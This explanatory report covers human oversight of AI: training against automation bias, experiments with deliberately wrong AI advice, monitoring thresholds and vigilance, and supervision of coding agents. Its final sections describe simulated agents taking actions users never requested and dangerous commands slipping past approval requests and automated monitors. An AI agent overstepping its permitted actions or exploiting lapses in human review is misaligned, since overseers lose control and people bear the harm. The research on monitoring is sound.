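The provider's instructions for use should cover the tool's purpose and known errors, but the employer has to add examples from its own experience. A provider may know that background noise causes mistakes without knowing that many of this employer's applicants record themselves in shared flats. The technician's figures and the recruiters' past corrections are good sources of these examples.

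Part of reading the output is knowing how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to the applicant. If three misheard words can turn a 66 into a 61, the manager has little reason to prefer an applicant with 64 to one with 62. A multiple-choice question about the meaning of "fit" would not test whether the manager understands this.

A manager can also define automation bias correctly and still show it, so the test has to measure behaviour. The manager rates each interview without the tool's score, then sees the score and may change the rating. The informative cases are those where the manager and the tool disagree. If the manager was right in ten of them but deferred to the tool in four, that 40 percent measures automation bias. If the tool was right in another ten and the manager refused to change the rating in six, that 60 percent measures the opposite fault, rejecting good advice.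 An employer needs both figures, because a course that only makes people suspicious of the tool will reduce automation bias but lead them to reject more good advice.

The rule for overriding the system probably deserves the most training time. "Use your professional judgment" is hard to teach and even harder to test. A specific rule, such as "set the score aside if the transcript gets a key answer wrong", is much easier to teach and test, but it won't cover errors that nobody foresaw. The course therefore also needs some cases that no rule covers, followed by a discussion of why people decided as they did.

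The technician and the compliance officer need different courses. The technician might have to recognise that a five-point gap among 12 applicants could easily be chance, and that the same gap among 400 is less likely to be. The compliance officer would practise deciding whether a real gap is unfair.

### Practice on wrong outputs

Several of these tests depend on outputs that the trainer knows to be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, suggests that clinicians practice with simulations that include intentionally wrong AI recommendations. It also suggests that they make a first assessment independently of the AI, use structured checks for contradictions, and pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with what they see at the bedside.

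Medical schools have begun to try similar exercises. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year students that began with a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then worked in a web application with a built-in AI chatbot.

The choice of cases largely determines what such practice teaches. It is easy to catch a transcript that says an applicant "managed a team of bees", but one that drops the word "not" from an answer can still make sense, and only someone who listens to the recording will notice the error. A useful set contains both kinds of error, mixed with plenty of correct transcripts.

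Small tests are unreliable. A manager who catches 60 percent of errors over the long run has about a one in six chance of catching at least eight in a test with ten errors, but well under a 1 percent chance of catching at least 40 in a test with 50. A ten-error test is enough to start a discussion, but an employer deciding who may oversee the tool needs a longer one, perhaps spread over several sessions.

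### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

Researchers studied whether professional experience protects people from automation bias long before employers started to write AI courses. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a well-known example, a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and were shown a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

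| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of readers were about equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but still got fewer than half of the mammograms right. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not predict error rates in a hospital.

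A more recent simulation found a larger benefit from professional training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents at two levels of training judged written breast-imaging cases. The senior residents' odds of automation bias were 0.09 times those of the junior residents. If the junior residents accepted a wrong estimate half the time, the senior ones would do so about 8 percent of the time. Because the study had only 20 participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

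Both studies concern skill in radiology, and neither compared people with and without training in AI. They give an employer some reason to choose overseers who are good at assessing interviews and to keep them in practice.

### Physicians after a 20-hour AI course

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

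Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical sources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

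The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with faulty advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with faulty advice.

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. The physicians did not have to use the advice, but about 70 percent consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

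In the trial, physicians were still misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of training, which is probably more than most employers will offer. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points, or the same 14 that the trained physicians lost. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* also lacks an untrained group, since all 60 of its participants had received AI training.

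The comparison group also received good advice instead of no advice, so part of the 14-point gap may come from missing useful help rather than from being misled. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline. Wrong advice can therefore do harm, but the Lahore trial did not measure how much of its gap came from being misled.

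### Recruiters and bankers who received a warning

The largest experiment on hiring comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

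The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to use a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to use a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men and Germans.

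The professionals received no training, but the researchers told them which kind of AI they had. They told users of the generic AI that it considered gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would avoid this. The two groups followed their AI's recommendations equally often, and the generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians.

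The warning did not make the professionals follow the discriminatory AI any less than the fair one. They had a financial reason to follow it, though, because it predicted performance more accurately than the fair one, and most participants would have earned more by accepting every recommendation from either system. The finding is weak evidence about training in general, but it bears directly on the part of a course that tells people about a tool's known bias.

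The professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it would improve the decision. The professionals used their freedom partly to favour applicants who matched their own preferences, and the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. A course that taught recruiters only to distrust AI could make this worse.

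In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. When fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. Training for overseers therefore has to state which takes priority, preferably with a manager present who has the authority to commit the company to it.

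EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research, recommends that decision-makers get training, guidelines for overriding the AI, and access to data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals are reasonable given the interviews, but the experiment did not test them.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closest to comparing trained people with untrained ones. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, which teaches all its cadets the basics of AI and how to work with it. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under, who had attended university.

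The participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by checking the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main analysis uses the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's recommendation themselves.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages are calculated from a total that includes trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

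The cadets also responded more to information about the adviser's quality than the public did, a sensitivity that teaching overseers about a system's limits is supposed to produce. The cadets switched in 8.5 percent of trials when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

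However, Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, and the cadets were better at the task before they received any advice, with 77 percent correct in the practice round against 52 percent for the public. The public was surveyed in 2022, three years before the cadets, and many people became familiar with AI in between.

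The study's analysis gives some reason to doubt that AI training explains the cadets' advantage. When it controlled for group, people with more knowledge and experience of AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The advantage could come from the cadets' broader military training, how the academy selects them, or how seriously they took the exercise.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice about as often as the public did, in 44.4 percent of trials compared with 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

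That conclusion is less certain than the one about wrong advice, because the measure seems to count everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, including people who were already right. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, you would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, right or wrong. The analysis contains 516, so it almost certainly includes trials where the cadet and the AI agreed.

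The AI also failed more often in the experiment than it would in daily oversight. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An overseer who does well when the AI makes many mistakes may do worse in a job where only one score in fifty is badly wrong.

### Changing the screen and the task

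An employer can also change what overseers see. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each physician assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

Half of the design resembles the 2025 trial, but both groups received the faulty advice. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The group with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

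Because the researchers randomised the cues among trained physicians, the trial is good evidence that a change to the screen can help people who have already been trained. It does not show that cues work better than training, because this trial also had no untrained group. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't separate their effects.

The traffic light probably accounted for much of the effect, because it showed physicians which recommendations to doubt. For the interview tool, a similar light might turn red when transcripts from two other programs differ from the first program's. It would help less if all three programs mistranscribed the same accents, and a manager might come to rely on the green light as uncritically as on the original score.

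Other changes to the screen have had mixed results. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people for an experiment with difficult questions that a version of GPT-4 answered correctly 75 percent of the time. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall.

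In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues let participants research the model's answers online. Participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. AI courses often advise people to check answers themselves, and this result suggests that people also need to learn how to look for evidence against an answer.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias either, and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also notes that people defer to the AI more when its output is harder to verify. For the interview tool, a button that plays the recording at the doubtful word may be more useful than a written explanation of the applicant's score of 61.

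The effort of making a correction also affects how well people catch errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment cited in the International AI Safety Report 2026, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from ten tables in company reports. The researchers had planted four types of error that language models commonly make. Participants who had to correct wrong figures as well as flag them accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them.

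People who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught errors more reliably than people who had viewed it favourably. The experiment did not train anyone or try to change their attitudes, so it does not show that courses should teach scepticism. Employers can apply the result on effort more easily. If the hiring manager has to calculate a replacement score for every override, the employer can remove that step and let the manager mark the score as unreliable instead.

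### What training has been shown to change

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to training or no training and then gave both groups faulty AI advice, so employers cannot use them to estimate how many errors a course prevents. The West Point results are consistent with training helping, and the physicians' results show that it does not prevent every error. The experiments provide no good evidence that training makes people better at accepting correct advice, which matters just as much for the quality of decisions.

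On-screen cues have stronger evidence, from a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, but only as an addition to training. Practice on wrong outputs is a sensible recommendation, but these studies did not compare it with a lecture. Employers have to include some of this practice anyway, because nothing else in the curriculum shows whether an overseer can recognise a bad score.

A large employer could run the missing comparison between trained and untrained recruiters at little extra cost. Suppose it has 40 recruiters to train and can teach only 20 at a time. It could choose the first 20 at random, then test all 40 between the two courses. Each recruiter would assess 30 interviews, 10 of them with a wrong score. If the trained recruiters catch seven of the wrong scores on average and the others catch five, the course appears to work, provided that the trained group does not also overturn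 more correct scores.

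## Monitoring day after day: workload, attention and measurement

Trained overseers spend most of their time reviewing outputs that have nothing wrong with them. In a normal week, the hiring manager watches the videos that the role sheet calls for and records which scores they set aside and why. The technician reads the system's logs and alerts and updates a few figures on how the tool performs across all applicants.

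The AI Act requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but it doesn't list the figures they should track. The European standard on logging and human oversight was still a working draft in early 2026, according to Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Gaube and colleagues suggest watching for outputs that depart from their usual distribution, broken rules of the field, disagreement with outside benchmarks, and signs that the system now works in a different setting from the one it was trained for. For the interview tool, a monitoring sheet could look like this:

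| Measure | How to work it out | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Wrong scores found in a random sample, divided by the sample size | Reviewers miss some errors |
| Error rate by group | The same, separately for second-language speakers and others | Small groups give unstable figures |
| Override rate | Scores the manager set aside, divided by scores the manager saw | It falls when the tool improves and also when the manager stops looking |
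| Drift | This month's scores, warnings and mix of applicants, compared with a reference month | Scores can stay level while accuracy falls |
| Review time | Typical time the manager spends on each case | An open video is not necessarily a watched one |

The override rate is the easiest of these to collect, but it is probably also the hardest to interpret. If the manager set aside 6 percent of scores in March and 2 percent in June, either the tool or the manager's attention may have changed. To tell which, the technician needs a second measure that doesn't depend on the manager's attention, such as a colleague's careful check of a random sample.

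### Ten thousand cases a month

Suppose a recruitment agency runs the tool on 10,000 applicants a month, and 1 percent of the scores are badly wrong. An overseer reviews every case, catches 60 percent of the wrong scores and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the good ones.

| | Wrong scores | Good scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

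Only about one flag in nine is right, because there are 99 times as many good scores as wrong ones and 5 percent of the good ones are flagged. If the agency overturned every flagged score without checking it, errors would rise from 100 to 535.

At two minutes a case, the full review takes about 333 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time people. That doesn't include the second look at the 555 flags. A more accurate tool would make the flags even less useful. If only 0.1 percent of scores were wrong, the same overseer would catch 6 errors and raise about 500 false flags, so one flag in 84 would be right.

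Whether so much checking is worthwhile depends on the loss a missed error causes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. An overseer who catches 60 percent of errors in two minutes has a κ of about 2.2 minutes. In the model, checking is worthwhile if the error rate is higher than κ/(c − R), where c is the loss from a missed error and R is the time it takes to repair one that the reviewer found, both in minutes.

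If 1 percent of scores are wrong, checking is worthwhile once a missed error does about 220 minutes' more harm than a caught one. If the difference is about nine hours, the ideal checking time is two minutes per case. The model leaves out time lost to false flags, so the real threshold is higher. The agency may also misjudge the difference, because most of the harm from a missed error falls on an applicant who never hears about it.

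### Checking a sample

The agency could instead check 300 randomly chosen cases, which takes ten hours. If 1 percent of all scores were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A sample with no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Showing that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q cases without an error, a rule of thumb Lijo takes from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The agency would need about 3,000 such cases to show that the rate is below 0.1 percent.

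This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors needs about 500 clean cases to support the same claim. The agency should therefore spend more than two minutes on each sampled case, perhaps by comparing the whole recording with the transcript.

A sample of 300 also gives little information about small groups. If one applicant in ten is a second-language speaker, the sample contains about 30 of them, and 30 cases without errors show only that the group's error rate is below about 10 percent. An agency that knows the tool has trouble with these applicants should draw a separate sample of 300 from that group.

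Random sampling measures how well the tool works but protects few individuals. On average, a sample of 300 cases contains 3 of the month's 100 wrong scores, and the other 97 go uncorrected unless something else catches them. Most organisations will therefore want to combine a random sample with a targeted review of the cases most likely to be wrong.

Experts tend to turn to targeted review only after trying to read everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops were small, and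 the researchers studied how participants worked and felt, not how many errors each approach caught.

Targeted review can only find the kinds of error that someone expects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments, compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with adding ordinary review. When the AI detected 60 percent of the detectable errors, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary review raised that to 25. With perfect detection, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review helped most when the AI was weak, because it can find errors in cases the AI didn't flag.

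The random sample and the review of noisy recordings need separate records. If the manager finds 20 errors among 100 noisy recordings, that does not mean the tool's overall error rate is 20 percent. An agency that mixed these cases into its random sample would get an error rate that is accurate neither for noisy recordings nor for recordings overall.

### Thresholds that allow for chance

An organisation should set its thresholds before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad figure. It can use a trial period to establish a baseline, then decide how far a measure may move before someone must act and how many false alarms it will accept to catch real problems early.

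The technician's Monday comparison of average scores by language group uses a three-point threshold. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each group has 50 applicants, the averages will differ by three points or more in about one week in three, even if the tool treats both groups alike. With 400 applicants in each group, this happens in about one week in 200. A small employer could combine several weeks of scores before comparing the groups, or treat a single gap as a reason to look more closely.

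Error counts need the same allowance. If the agency checks 300 random cases a month and 1 percent of scores are normally wrong, it should expect three errors. An alarm set at eight errors would go off falsely about once in seven years. But if the error rate doubled, the agency would find eight or more errors in only about one month in four. With 1,000 cases and a threshold of 18, false alarms would be about as rare, and a doubled error rate would set off the alarm in about seven months out of ten.

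An organisation can set a lower threshold if the first response to crossing it takes little work. Five errors in a sample of 300 might lead the agency to check another 300 that week, while ten might lead it to pause the scoring. Whoever is responsible for the threshold also has to know whom to tell when a figure crosses it.

The system itself can raise some alerts. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends that systems show their confidence in each output and transfer unusual cases to a person. It also warns deployers not to assume that systems will do this by default. A system may be poor at detecting its own limits, and even one that detects high uncertainty may continue if it has no built-in way to stop.

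### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

Two overseers who are equally good at telling right outputs from wrong ones can still make very different mistakes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, explain this using signal detection theory, which psychologists have long used to study perception. The theory separates sensitivity (how well someone can detect errors) from response bias (how readily they report an error given the evidence they see).

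Researchers calculate sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) from the same two figures. H is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer flags, and F is the share of good outputs that the overseer flags. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a positive value means that the overseer is reluctant to flag. The agency's overseer, who flags 60 percent of wrong outputs and 5 percent of good ones, has a d′ of 1.90 and a c of 0.70.

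The table shows what happens if this overseer becomes more or less willing to flag but no better at seeing errors.

| Willingness to flag | Wrong scores caught (of 100) | Good scores flagged (of 9,900) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 33 | 99 | 1 in 4 |
| As in the example | 60 | 495 | 1 in 9 |
| High | 80 | About 1,440 | 1 in 19 |

The best row depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false flag. In the standard version of the theory, the middle row is ideal if a missed error is about 26 times as bad. Telling staff to "be more careful" will probably move them down the table, which may not be what the agency wants.

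Better evidence can raise sensitivity instead. If a button that plays the recording at the doubtful word raised d′ from 1.90 to 2.50, the overseer would catch 80 errors and still raise only 495 false flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that an overseer's accuracy can change because they distinguish errors from correct output better or because they flag output more readily, and that the two call for different remedies. The paper discusses AI models that oversee other AI systems, but the point applies to people too.

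*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes how an AI recommendation can change how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and so which errors the analyst makes. An overall accuracy figure can hide this problem.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair outputs, where the overseer first needs a standard of fairness. Suppose second-language speakers score four points lower on average than first-language speakers, although the tool transcribes both groups equally well. The gap breaks a rule that average scores should be equal, but not a rule that the tool should be equally accurate for everyone. Two overseers using different standards could therefore disagree about every flag even if neither missed anything.

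### Why attention falls when errors are rare

The calculations so far assume that the overseer catches 60 percent of errors all month. People who watch for rare events are usually less consistent. In experiments the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a clock face in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour.

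Lisanne Bainbridge drew on this research in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article on industrial process control. She argued that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the automation, which people do badly. She noted that requiring the operator to keep a log may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

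Bainbridge's other irony is that the operator has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, but automation has removed the daily practice that would maintain the necessary skills. A 2025 observational study by Budzyń and colleagues suggests that doctors can lose skills this way. After Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall.

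Apart from any effect of boredom, errors are easier to miss when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Later experiments by Wolfe's group traced this mainly to response bias, meaning that people who rarely find anything start to require more evidence before they report a find.

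Some of this may be a sensible response to a wrong belief. In Lijo's model, a person who thinks errors are rarer than they are spends less time checking. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers that checked briefs containing nine figures each. A reviewer given an error rate ten times too low checked seven fewer figures than one given the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none. A false belief about reliability can therefore cause missed errors without any fatigue, though people may respond less sharply than the AI reviewers did.

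Software developers who supervise AI agents show a similar decline. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent, which asks permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked it about 17 percent of the time when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would at work, but the drop within sessions is consistent with Mackworth's and Wolfe's results.

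### Rotation, a shared watch and planted errors

EU rules say that an airport baggage screener should not normally review a continuous flow of X-ray images for more than 20 minutes, and must then do something else for at least 10. Mackworth's experiments support such breaks, since his observers largely avoided the decline in detection when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Nobody seems to have established the right interval for reviewing AI outputs. An agency could find its own by comparing the share of errors that reviewers catch early and late in a shift.

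A second reviewer can also help, but doubles the work to 667 hours. Suppose two people each catch 60 percent of errors and wrongly flag 5 percent of good scores, and their mistakes are independent. If the agency acts when either one flags a score, it catches 84 errors instead of 60, but false flags rise from 495 to about 965. If it acts only when both flag a score, it catches 36 errors and false flags fall to about 25. As with biometric matches, real reviewers' mistakes overlap, so the gain will be smaller. It probably makes more sense to use two reviewers for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

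Planting known errors can help keep reviewers attentive and measure how many errors they catch. At many airports, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the test item. The agency could do the same by adding 100 recordings with known transcription errors to the month's 10,000, which would take a little over three extra hours to review. It would have to remove the test recordings before the invitations go out.

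If the overseer catches 60 of the 100, their true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. The agency can use this rate to estimate how many real errors it missed, more easily than with any other figure on the monitoring sheet. For example, if second looks confirm 60 wrong scores among the month's real cases, a 60 percent catch rate means there were probably around 100 wrong scores, of which about 40 were missed.

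If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the agency will overestimate how well its overseers catch errors. It can reduce this risk by reusing real errors that earlier reviews missed, and by changing the planted errors often enough that staff don't recognise them.

Planted cases also make errors less rare, though 100 of them would only raise the share from 1 to 2 percent. Wolfe's group found a more efficient way to use them, in short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback. This practice helped volunteers keep a suitable threshold when targets then became rare. A hiring manager could start each session with ten recordings, half of them with known errors, and see the answers immediately. This is reasonable to test, but the volunteers were searching pictures, and the effect may not carry over fully to transcripts.

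### Agents that act faster than people can read

Staff can review an interview score at their own pace, but an AI agent may read files, run commands and send messages in the time it takes a person to read one line of its log. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, the person can't check them as they happen and can only judge more generally whether the results are acceptable.

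Developers have moved in this direction as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of its coding agent let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. (A turn is a stretch of work between one instruction and the agent's next stop.)

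Anthropic interprets the increase in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible. But people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). They were evidently watching whether the work was going well, but they might not notice a dangerous command.

Approval requests give weaker protection than they appear to. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked the planted dangerous command only 13.6 percent of the time. Anthropic also found that users approve 97 percent of requests, though this high rate is not a fault in itself, since most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from earlier research on permissions that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it or consider its consequences.

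*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that the agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Code review can miss an action such as reading a password file, because the action may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others did. The survey doesn't show why, but it suggests that knowing about the risk is not enough to make developers review actions closely.

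The amount of finished work can also grow faster than the number of people who check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company that set out in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. By April 2026 it had succeeded. The total number of proposed changes had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

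| Share of proposed code changes | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |

As the workload grew, the typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

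The company saw no obvious harm from this. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, which He and colleagues consider evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also point out that reversals don't capture every defect, outage or maintenance problem. Tests, or developers who later work on the same code, may catch a missed error within days. There are no such checks for a wrongly rejected job applicant, so an agency that thinned out its reviews in the same way might not discover its mistakes for years.

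### Checkpoints fixed in advance

If people can't review each action, they can decide beforehand where the agent must stop. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build on the anticipatory oversight that Baum and Laux describe. They argue that approving every action removes the autonomy that makes the agent useful, while a person who reviews only overall patterns may learn of a harm only after it has built up. They propose limits in the form of rules, constraints, values and conditions for escalation, which the person responsible revises after inspecting the agent's logs.

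For an agent that sifts applications and has access to the agency's email and calendar, the rules might include these:

- The agent may offer interview times from a list that the manager has approved.
- It may draft rejections, but only a person can send them.
- It must stop and ask if an applicant mentions a disability or requests an adjustment.
- It must halt if it shortlists fewer than 10 percent or more than 30 percent of a day's applicants.

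Baum and colleagues identify four places where such an arrangement can fail. The agency might forget to write a rule for applicants who apply twice (specification). The software might apply "mentions a disability" only to messages that contain the word "disability" (translation). The agent might break a rule it received correctly (compliance). Or nobody might read the logs (inspection). The list helps an organisation find the cause of a problem, but the proposal is philosophical and includes no trial of whether it reduces harm.

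In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved actions one by one, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

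People who set rules in advance blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than those who approved each action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Their rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

The participants had mostly postponed their decisions by choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. An "ask" rule brings back the approval request that people tend to click through. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. Advance rules may work better if a specialist writes them for an organisation and uses "never" more often, but the experiment did not test that.

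Which checkpoints staff review probably matters as much as how many. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject only 3 percent of its requests to carry out single actions, but 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but users can compare a plan with what they wanted before any harm is possible. In hiring, a manager may get more from reviewing the agent's proposed shortlist criteria on Monday than from approving 300 emails over the week.

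Developers' preferences support this. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents' actions should be limited, easy to observe or reversible. Reversibility gives an overseer more time. For example, if rejection emails are held for 24 hours before they are sent, a manager who reads slowly can still correct them.

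### What automated monitors can take over

Automated checks don't get less reliable over a long session, which makes them a natural candidate for the monitoring tasks that people do worst. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands past an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89 percent), regardless of session length. These included 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked 6 that the check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

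In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for individual and team users of its coding agent, replacing requests for approval. The company was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it measured H but not F, the share of safe commands that each side would have blocked.

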